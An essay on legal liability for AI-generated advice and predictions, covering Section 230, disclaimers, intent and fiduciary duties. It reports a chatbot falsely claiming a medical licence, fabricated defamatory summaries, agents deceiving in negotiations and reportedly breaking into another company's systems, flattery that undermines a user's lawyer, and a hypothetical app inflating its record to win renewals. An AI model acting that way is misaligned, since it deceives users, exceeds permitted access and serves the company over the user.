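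Section 230 fits the example app badly because the app writes its own tips. A Daily Journal article discusses a defamation suit in which a company called Wolf River says Google's AI-generated search summaries made false claims about it. The article points out that earlier Section 230 cases, even those about recommendation algorithms, concerned material that third parties had written. In those cases the website chose what to show people, whereas Wolf River says the false claims were new.

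A provider could reply that its model learned everything from other people's writing and composes an answer only when a user asks for one. The phrase "in whole or in part" in Section 230 weakens that reply. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* reports that a court applied the phrase to a data broker that compiled files on people for sale. The court treated the broker as responsible for creating the files, even though it had not invented the facts in them. A language model does more than the broker did when it turns its training data into a new sentence, and much more when that sentence is false and appears in no source.

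As of October 2025, no court had decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content (Fortune, 2025). The Daily Journal article also found no court that had explicitly extended the immunity to such content. AI companies have reasons not to force a ruling. Justice Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that AI output might fall outside the statute, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance AI companies from it when senators asked him that year.

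OpenAI also did not claim internet immunity in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case about a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. It won in May 2025 under ordinary defamation rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI saw no reason to risk an adverse ruling on immunity when it could win without raising it. The plaintiffs in the Florida State University shooting case expect OpenAI to claim immunity, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

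The two defences are also in tension. To use Section 230, a provider has to say that the words came from someone else, but its best First Amendment argument, apart from those based on its users' rights, is that the words express its own choices. A lawyer can argue both in the alternative, but a judge who accepts one will find the other harder to believe.

Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by basing their claims on the provider's own design, such as a missing age check or warnings that fade during long conversations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the immunity is most likely to apply when a claim treats an online service as a publisher.

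Some of an app's content could still qualify for immunity. If the example app reproduces a racing columnist's tip word for word, with her name on it, the provider has a good claim to immunity for that tip. If the app summarises her column and adds a trainer's remark that she never reported, immunity does not cover the remark. An accurate summary of a false column is harder to classify, because the app wrote the sentence but the falsehood came from the columnist. Character Technologies could likewise argue that it only hosted a user's description of Emilie, but it could hardly argue the same about her licence number.

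## Do disclaimers protect the seller?

Sellers of predictions try to protect themselves from lawsuits and prosecution by warning customers not to rely on what they buy. TrackWiz labels its racing app as entertainment, Beck Ravenswood put up signs in the Serpent's Key, and most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. A warning can change what a reasonable customer believes, so it helps most where liability depends on that belief, and much less where the law punishes a false statement or requires a licence.

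### Entertainment and careless advice

New York's fortune-telling law gives disclaimers more weight than most laws do, because it exempts anyone who tells fortunes purely as part of a show. A sign reading "for entertainment only" is good evidence that a tarot reader qualifies, but a reader who charges a worried customer $400 to lift a curse isn't putting on a show, even if the sign is posted. California's touting law has no such exemption, and a seller who invents a record of winning tips has still lied even if he says the tips are just for fun.

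A customer who sues over careless advice must show that she reasonably relied on it, and a clear warning can defeat that argument. A disclaimer protected the bank in *Hedley Byrne*, where the advice went to another business. English judges have been less willing to let professionals rely on disclaimers against ordinary buyers. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a woman had paid for a firm of surveyors to value a modest house. The surveyors disclaimed responsibility and failed to notice that someone had removed the chimney breasts and left the brickwork above without proper support. It later collapsed. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable under a 1977 statute, because surveyors could insure against mistakes far more easily than buyers could bear the losses, and because they knew that most buyers of cheap houses relied on the valuation.

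A subscriber to the example app is closer to that buyer than to an advertising agency checking a client's credit. British law now also stops a business from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury that its negligence causes. American law varies by state. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made patients sign before admission. A provider of health answers could reply that nobody needs an app the way patients need a hospital. That distinction is fair, but it is weaker for users who can't afford a doctor.

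### Why the warnings worked in Georgia

The main ruling in favour of AI warnings is *Walters v. OpenAI*. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and already had a copy of the complaint. When he pasted parts of it into ChatGPT, he got an accurate summary. When he supplied only a link, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open documents online, but after he kept trying, it produced a fictitious summary that accused Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

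Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's output that way. ChatGPT's replies had included notices that it couldn't read the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, OpenAI's terms included a warning about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up.

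The court also treated the warnings as evidence that OpenAI had taken care, which mattered to the separate question of negligence. Walters argued that it was careless to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make false statements. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care the company took. Walters would have lost anyway, since he admitted that he had suffered no damage.

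Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, draws only limited lessons from such a weak case. He notes that if OpenAI's general disclaimers were enough to defeat liability, suits like this would be pointless. The history of the case suggests that they weren't quite enough. OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the suit by citing the warning in its terms, and the court refused in January 2024, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). OpenAI won later, with evidence about what one sceptical reader had seen and believed.

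AEI commented that the outcome of *Walters v. OpenAI* gives AI companies an incentive to disclose their products' problems. The protection that disclaimers offer may weaken over time. Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that as people come to trust AI more, courts may find it harder to assume that a warned user didn't take an answer as fact.

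People who sue over bad advice are in a different position from Riehl because they believed the answer and acted on it. Scott Winters, for example, stayed in his recliner. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026) describes another suit, by a man who alleges that ChatGPT's advice on treating his mental health problems led to a crisis. OpenAI can still argue that these users should have known better, but it would have to explain why a general warning about mistakes should outweigh a specific, confident answer to the user's own question.

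### When the product contradicts the notice

Character.AI has the same problem in a more serious form. In Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), a company spokesperson said that every chat prominently displays a notice that characters are fictional, and that other notices tell users not to rely on characters for professional advice. But when the state's investigator asked the chatbot Emilie whether it was licensed, the question those notices were meant to answer, it said yes.

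According to Dechert, part of the company's defence concerns what a user can reasonably claim after reading that the conversation is fictional. That would be a good defence against a customer suing for negligent misrepresentation, but it fits Pennsylvania's claim badly because the state doesn't have to show that anyone believed Emilie or was harmed. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) also thinks the disclaimer defence may be weak against the state's allegations.

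A disclaimer can even be used against the seller. The law firm Cooley warns that regulators may use a company's disclaimers as evidence that it knew the law. In Georgia, OpenAI's warnings were evidence of care, but in a licensing case the words "this is not medical advice" could suggest that the company foresaw people using its product for medical advice. Cooley adds that a disclaimer doesn't change whether software is a medical device under federal law. The Food and Drug Administration looks at a product's design, advertising and actual use to decide its intended purpose. The firm cites a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, in which a federal judge held that a maker can't escape the rules merely by saying it didn't intend to sell a medical device.

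New York's bill S7263 would write this scepticism into law. The May 2026 version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), is much narrower than the original. It replaces the ban on "substantive" answers with a ban on knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, which removes much of the free speech problem. It also drops private suits and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day.

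The amended bill requires a company to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI, but it does not accept that disclosure as a defence. This is harsh but sensible, because a user can know she is talking to software and still believe its claim to be licensed. The bill protects a company when a user deliberately gets round its terms or safeguards. Some of the false doctors Spotlight PA's reporter found might fall under that exception, since the reporter had to write their descriptions himself. The bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee after 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and it will lapse at the end of the year unless the legislature passes it.

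### OpenAI's rule on tailored advice

Providers also set limits in their usage policies, which customers accept with the product. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, revised in late October 2025, prohibit the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Many users took this clause to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions.

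ChatGPT continued to answer medical and legal questions, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* explained. The clause wasn't new that week, because a copy of the policies printed on 3 October already contains it. Even before that, OpenAI's rules for developers required a qualified professional to review tailored legal, medical or financial advice. According to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, OpenAI made the revisions essentially to try to limit its liability for what its tools produce. Google and Anthropic use disclaimers in the same way, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*.

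The clause may not shift much liability. A woman who asks ChatGPT about her own rash isn't providing advice to anyone, so on its natural reading she hasn't broken the rule. ChatGPT is advising her, and OpenAI now offers a health product that invites such questions. The clause makes more sense as a rule for companies that build on OpenAI's models, such as the example app's provider. If the app ran on one of those models, its health and legal answers would need a professional's involvement, and its racing page might violate the same list's ban on "real money gambling". OpenAI could cut the provider off for breaking either rule. A subscriber couldn't enforce the policy herself, but she could show a jury that the provider had agreed to involve a professional and hadn't done so.

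### Duties that a notice can't remove

A disclaimer protects a seller least when its advertising is false. The FTC warned in its 1983 policy statement that accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. So a line in the app's terms that "answers may be inaccurate" wouldn't protect a provider that advertised "expert-level" without evidence for it.

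Vague warnings also don't protect a seller who knows of a more serious problem. In a 1996 securities case, a federal judge in New York compared this to warning a hiking companion about a possible ditch when you know the Grand Canyon is a foot away. "Past results are no guarantee" is that kind of warning if the provider knows that the tips it rates as 90% likely to win do so only 60% of the time.

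The limits on disclaimers are stricter for investment advisers. The Investment Advisers Act voids any contract term that waives a client's protection under the Act. In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC rejected statements that an adviser won't act as a fiduciary, along with blanket waivers of conflicts of interest. In 2022 it fined Comprehensive Capital Management $50,000, partly because the firm's contract appeared to limit its liability to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, which might have led ordinary clients to believe wrongly that they had no other claims. An adviser and a client can still agree on what the service covers, and the fiduciary duty then applies within that scope.

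### Do people see warnings, and do they act on them?

Warnings in chatbots' answers became rarer as the models improved. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked each of a range of models 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

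The trend is probably real, but the starting point comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included a disclaimer in 81% of answers about mental health and in 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be fatal. The study also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a statement about the model. It accessed the models through the developers' interface, so it didn't test the fixed notices on chatbots' own websites.

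Sharma and colleagues also tested models on mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that disclaimers in those tests fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 27% of mammograms and 69% of X-rays, which would put a simple average of the four 2025 models at about 10%. More accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers. That may be reasonable for a developer, but it means users get fewer disclaimers from the systems they have more reason to trust.

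Experiments suggest that a warning's wording and position matter a great deal. Before revising its advertising guides in 2009, the FTC tested testimonials that carried either a prominent "Results not typical" or a longer, blunter disclaimer. Neither adequately stopped people from thinking the results were typical. A tipster who prints a happy subscriber's winnings above "individual results may vary" should expect readers to think those winnings are typical too.

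Warnings about a particular answer work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an invented AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still relied too much on some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The experiment used quiz questions, so it can't show what people frightened about their own symptoms would do.

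Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the people being advised worse off. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they inflated their advice further, and the people guessing didn't discount it enough to compensate. If the example app's provider earned commissions on the shares it picked, disclosing the commissions might satisfy its fiduciary duty and still leave subscribers worse off.

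### Which notices would help the example app?

Most of the obvious disclaimers would give the provider little protection, because its own product contradicts them. "Not financial advice" has no force when the product asks about a user's savings and then lists shares chosen to fit them. "For entertainment only" is hard to believe next to "Bet on it", and "not a substitute for a doctor" makes it unclear what the provider meant by "expert-level".

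A few specific notices would help protect the provider. It could tell a subscriber that it doesn't look at her debts or taxes and won't monitor a share after recommending it. If that notice is true and prominent, it limits the service she is buying. The SEC allows this, although each pick would still have to be in her interest. On the racing page, an honest probability beside each tip would make it harder for a losing bettor to claim that the provider promised a win.

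The health answers need to warn users who describe dangerous symptoms. For the subscriber with back pain who had lost feeling between her legs, an answer that began "These symptoms can mean permanent nerve damage, so go to hospital now" might have prevented her injury. A sentence in the terms of service about the limits of AI would not have helped her. If she had ignored the warning to go to hospital, the provider would have had a much better defence than any disclaimer.

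## How can rules about knowledge and loyalty apply to software?

Some rules on selling predictions depend more on what the seller knew and whose interests he served than on what the buyer read. California's rule against touting applies only if the tout knows his statement is false, and a registered investment adviser must put clients first. A human seller usually knows whether he believes what he writes, but a chatbot composes its answer when the user asks, and often nobody at the company reads it first.

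Suppose a subscriber asks the example app how its racing tips did last season, and it answers that 62% won. The provider's files record 310 winners from 1,000 tips, or 31%. The false answer may persuade her to bet, but it isn't obvious that anyone lied.

Much depends on where the 62% came from. Perhaps the marketing team made it up and put it in the provider's written instructions to the model. Or perhaps nobody connected the files to the model, and it generated a plausible number.

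### Looking for knowledge inside the company

The case is easy when the marketing team knew the figure was false and the app only delivered it. A company has no mind, but since 1909 the US Supreme Court has allowed prosecutors to convict a corporation for what an employee did as part of the job. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) accepts that a simple AI system in this position may be an "innocent agent", like a child whom an adult uses to commit a crime.

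Proving what a company knew is harder when the knowledge is spread among its employees. Perhaps a copywriter took the 62% from an old spreadsheet and believed it, while an analyst knew the real figure. In a 1987 case about a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Courts are less willing to do this for fraud. In 2004 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in a securities case that it would look only at the officials who made or approved a statement or supplied its wording.

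When the model generates the number, no employee writes the answer. The first subscriber to receive it therefore probably has no fraud claim, because nobody at the provider knew it was false. That changes once the provider has evidence of the problem, such as a screenshot sent to customer support or tests showing that the app makes up a record in 5% of the conversations in which someone asks for one. If 2,000 subscribers ask each month, the provider can expect about 100 false answers and be practically certain of at least one.

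In tort law, someone who is substantially certain that his act will cause harm can count as intending it. On its own, this rule would make the provider of almost any popular chatbot an intentional wrongdoer, since even a tiny error rate produces some false answers among millions. The American Law Institute's newer Restatement of tort law avoids a similar result by limiting the rule to harm to a particular victim or a small group. For example, a builder who knows that a long tunnel project will probably injure some workers does not intend their injuries.

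A better argument against the provider is that it had the true record and could have fixed the problem cheaply. If it left the false answers in place for months, a jury might infer that it wanted the sales they brought in. An email in which a manager rejects the fix because the inflated figure helps renewals would be much stronger evidence, and so would training records showing that the company rewarded the model for renewals and saw the false claims increase.

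Avoiding evidence of a problem may not protect a provider, because courts treat deliberate avoidance of knowledge, known as wilful blindness, as knowledge. Gervais and Nay argue that a company's failure to stress-test an opaque system in a high-risk setting may support an inference that it knew the danger. That goes somewhat further than the US Supreme Court's leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), where the court required a belief that the fact was highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In that case, the maker of a deep fryer had copied a competitor's design, then asked a lawyer whether the fryer infringed any patents without telling him about the copying. Under the court's test, a provider that never thought of testing its app is careless but not wilfully blind. If engineers warned that the app made up records and managers then cancelled the test, the provider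 would find it much harder to deny knowledge.

### Inferring intent from the system's behaviour

Gervais and Nay also propose looking at what the system did. They argue that legal intent has never depended simply on a person's inner thoughts. In a well-known Virginia case, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm had to go through with it, although he said he had been joking, because the buyer reasonably took him seriously. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no thoughts. So Gervais and Nay think courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and attribute it to the people or companies responsible for the system.

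One paper proposes considering how far the system acted on its own initiative, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it was and how risky the setting was. In one of the paper's experiments, AI agents kept to their assigned objective in all fifty trials despite successive obstacles. In another, agents negotiating with each other sometimes used deception.

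The made-up racing record meets most of these conditions. Nobody told the model to write 62%, the provider designed the app to seem expert, and nobody can fully reconstruct why that number appeared. Subscribers also risk money on the answer. But a single reply shows little persistence.

The main weakness of the approach is that persistence is evidence of purpose, but fraud also requires knowledge or recklessness about the truth. A system could persistently pursue renewals without having access to the real record. A court could have an expert test this by giving the model the true record and asking about last season 200 times, then repeating the test with an added instruction to stop subscribers from cancelling. If the model reported the correct figure of 31% almost every time in the first test but inflated it in 80 answers in the second, the pursuit of renewals probably caused the false answers,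 even though the correct figure was available. That would be about as close to a knowing lie as software could come, and the provider would have chosen the instruction that produced it.

Gervais and Nay would not treat an AI system as a criminal, because a court cannot meaningfully blame or punish it. They would ask whether the company was reckless in releasing it. Recklessness probably doesn't satisfy California's touting statute, so their approach would help a subscriber suing for fraud more than a prosecutor charging the company with touting.

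### The argument over intent in *Nippon Life*

Nippon Life has cited *The Phantom Agent* in its suit over ChatGPT's help with Graciela Dela Torre's attempt to reopen her settlement. Two of the suit's claims, for inducing her to break the agreement and for helping her abuse the court process, depend on knowledge and intent.

*When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File*, an article by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents insurers, reports that OpenAI quoted a court's description of language models as "word guessers" and argued that a word guesser cannot form an intention. Nippon Life answered that intent means goal-directed conduct, and that intent is a factual question a judge shouldn't decide before hearing evidence. According to Kalish, OpenAI replied that persistence is not enough, because what matters is whether the AI "desired" the outcome.

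If courts required desire in the human sense, no software could meet the test. Gervais and Nay respond that the law has often not required it. But their theory doesn't give Nippon Life everything it needs, because the defendant is OpenAI, and Nippon Life must show that OpenAI itself knew about the settlement. Nippon Life says that the way OpenAI trained the model shows its intent, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. A general aim of helping users is hardly an intention to break a contract OpenAI had never heard of. The monitoring allegation would be much more serious if an employee had read the conversation, but an automated scan for, say, violent threats would not tell anyone about a disability settlement.

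In the summer of 2026, Nippon Life found new evidence in OpenAI's statements about a break-in. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on their goal. *Insurer Wants More Briefing After It Says Posthack Comments Show ChatGPT Intent* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the insurer asked to file another brief about these statements. The incident shows that "word guesser" is a poor description of what OpenAI's systems can do, but it reveals very little about ChatGPT's conversation with Dela Torre, in which she brought up the settlement and decided what to file.

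OpenAI also argued that Nippon Life should pursue the litigant, Dela Torre, not the tool she used, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026). Dela Torre, who isn't a party to the case, sent the court a notice complaining that Nippon Life portrayed her as a calculating litigant in one case and as a helpless victim of ChatGPT in another. She has a point, because the more determined she already was to litigate, the less ChatGPT induced her to do.

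### Dropping intent and asking about care

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid most of this argument. They sometimes let the law presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable results of its actions. Where a rule requires a human to act knowingly or recklessly, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. They also hold that replacing a human with an AI system should not reduce anyone's duty.

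Ayres and Balkin base their case for the change on why the law considers a speaker's state of mind. In 2023 the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in a case about online threats to show that the defendant had some awareness of how his messages would come across. Without that protection, people might keep quiet for fear of making a mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program doesn't need it, because a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

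A company that fears lawsuits may make its model refuse useful questions, so users lose true answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that defamation law doesn't excuse a malicious lie just because readers wanted to hear it. That is right about the lie but doesn't address the loss of true answers. A standard of reasonable care partly solves this problem, because a company that tests its system sensibly would not have to pay for every error.

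If the marketing team invented the 62% figure, this approach adds nothing, because people lied and ordinary fraud law applies. If the model generated it, the subscriber's case becomes much easier, because she would not have to show that anyone knew the figure was false. Any careful provider would have expected customers to ask about past results, and this provider could have connected the files to the app, or made the app decline to answer, at little cost. But if the provider had taken these precautions and the app still misstated the record once in 50,000 answers, she would probably lose.

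The provider only had to foresee that the app might make up a record, even if nobody could have predicted the number 62. The article *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* rejects a developer's defence that a harm was unforeseeable because the path that led to it was novel or obscure.

Ayres and Balkin would divide responsibility among the companies in the supply chain according to what each did. The company that trained the underlying model has never seen the racing tips, so the provider that sells them would bear most of the blame. Contract and consumer law already get close to this result. Ayres and Balkin's proposal would matter most for fraud, where an honest human tipster who misremembers his record escapes liability but a provider with a carelessly run system would not. That difference is defensible when the remedy is compensation, but much harder to defend in a criminal statute, because a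 court could then jail people for a mistake they had not noticed.

### Information fiduciaries

A duty of loyalty is in one respect easier to apply to software than a rule against fraud, because fraud requires someone who knows the truth, while disloyalty mostly requires someone with a competing interest. A company has interests even if its software has none. In *Capital Gains*, the newsletter publisher's secret trading was enough, whether or not he believed in the shares he recommended.

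Balkin has argued since the 2010s that companies that collect personal data and invite trust should owe some of the duties that doctors and lawyers owe. He calls these companies information fiduciaries. A lawyer can't use what a client told her to profit at the client's expense, and Balkin would apply a similar rule to online services. He accepts that they may make money from data, so their duties would be narrower than a doctor's.

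Haupt bases a company's duties on the service it offers instead of the data. If a service would create fiduciary duties when a person provides it, she argues, a company that offers it must take on all of those duties. Her example is Talkspace, an app that connects users with therapists. She argues that its duties over data should overlap entirely with a therapist's ordinary duties, and that its health service should give accurate advice fitted to the patient and act in the patient's best interests, whatever technology it uses.

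Haupt assumed in 2019 that AI would not entirely replace human doctors for the time being, so a professional would still owe the duties. She expected the most difficulty with systems that advise patients directly, as the example app does. The obvious solution is to place the duties on the provider, which sets the app's goals and takes the fee. Ayres and Balkin agree that a company using AI to do a fiduciary's work must offer clients the highest standard of care.

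The best-known criticism of Balkin's idea is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) by Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen. They point out that directors of companies such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, who profit when users spend more time on the site and reveal more about themselves. A doctor's income doesn't normally depend on keeping patients hooked, so Khan and Pozen think comparing these companies to doctors makes them look more trustworthy than they are. They also worry that vague duties would distract lawmakers from changing the business model, for instance by restricting targeted advertising or breaking up dominant companies.

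Balkin has replied that directors must obey the law, so a statute could put users first without changing corporate law. That answers the legal objection but not the practical one, because a court would struggle to enforce loyalty when nearly all of a company's revenue comes from the conflict of interest. The criticism is weaker for the example app, whose subscribers pay for it directly, at least until the provider finds a second source of income.

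### Advertising and flattery

Suppose the provider begins to take commissions. The app can recommend two similar funds, one charging 0.1% a year and the other 0.9%, and only the expensive one pays the provider. If a subscriber invests $20,000 and both funds grow by 5% a year before fees, she will have about $7,400 less after twenty years in the expensive fund. Under a duty of loyalty, her lawyer could show that the commission gave the provider a reason to favour the worse fund, without having to show that anyone meant to cheat her.

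OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and promised that advertisements would not influence the answers. An outsider could check this promise by comparing ChatGPT's recommendations before and after a company buys advertising. A duty of loyalty would let users enforce the promise even if OpenAI later dropped it from its policies. Disclosure alone would protect users less, because in the coin-jar experiment advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice.

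Flattery is harder to classify because the user enjoys it. According to Houston Harbaugh, Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT told Dela Torre that her lawyer's correct advice had invalidated her feelings and amounted to emotional manipulation. A loyal adviser serves a client's interests, even when that disappoints her. If a company trains a model on users' ratings, and users rate answers that agree with them higher, the company profits from approval that may seriously harm the user.

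Software can please its users without being disloyal to them. Haupt describes how IBM changed its Watson system after doctors resisted taking orders from a computer. The new version sounded humble, gave the likelihood that its suggestion was useful and invited doctors to look for themselves. IBM wanted doctors to like the system, but the change also helped them judge the advice. A provider could test its app for harmful flattery by asking the same question neutrally and then with a user's mistaken opinion included. If the medical advice changes although the symptoms don't, the app is pleasing the user at the expense of her health.

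### Federal proposals to limit liability

Some federal proposals would protect AI developers from some liability. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national AI law. It asked Congress to override many state AI laws and to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. The administration argued that differing state rules would hold back American companies, and that AI development crosses state lines and affects national security. It also warned that open-ended liability could lead to excessive litigation.

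The argument about third parties is reasonable when a criminal misuses a general tool. But if Congress wrote the rule broadly, it might also help OpenAI against claims like Nippon Life's, which concern what a user did with ChatGPT's answers. It would do little for the example app's provider, because the provider's own product gave its customer a false record. The White House also said that states should remain free to enforce general laws against fraud.

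The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. A developer would have to publish information about the system's design and limits, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. Lummis argues that professionals who use a tool should remain responsible for their advice, and that developers need predictable rules to keep innovating. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends.

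Shielding a developer from liability when a professional uses its tool is sensible if the professional can catch the tool's mistakes. Haupt cites research on software that helps radiologists find cancers, which made weaker readers more reliable on fairly easy cases but could make experts worse at difficult ones. A developer that knows doctors tend to trust its system too much is better placed than any single doctor to correct the problem, and full immunity would weaken its reason to do so. The example app's provider could not claim this protection, because its subscribers get the answers directly.
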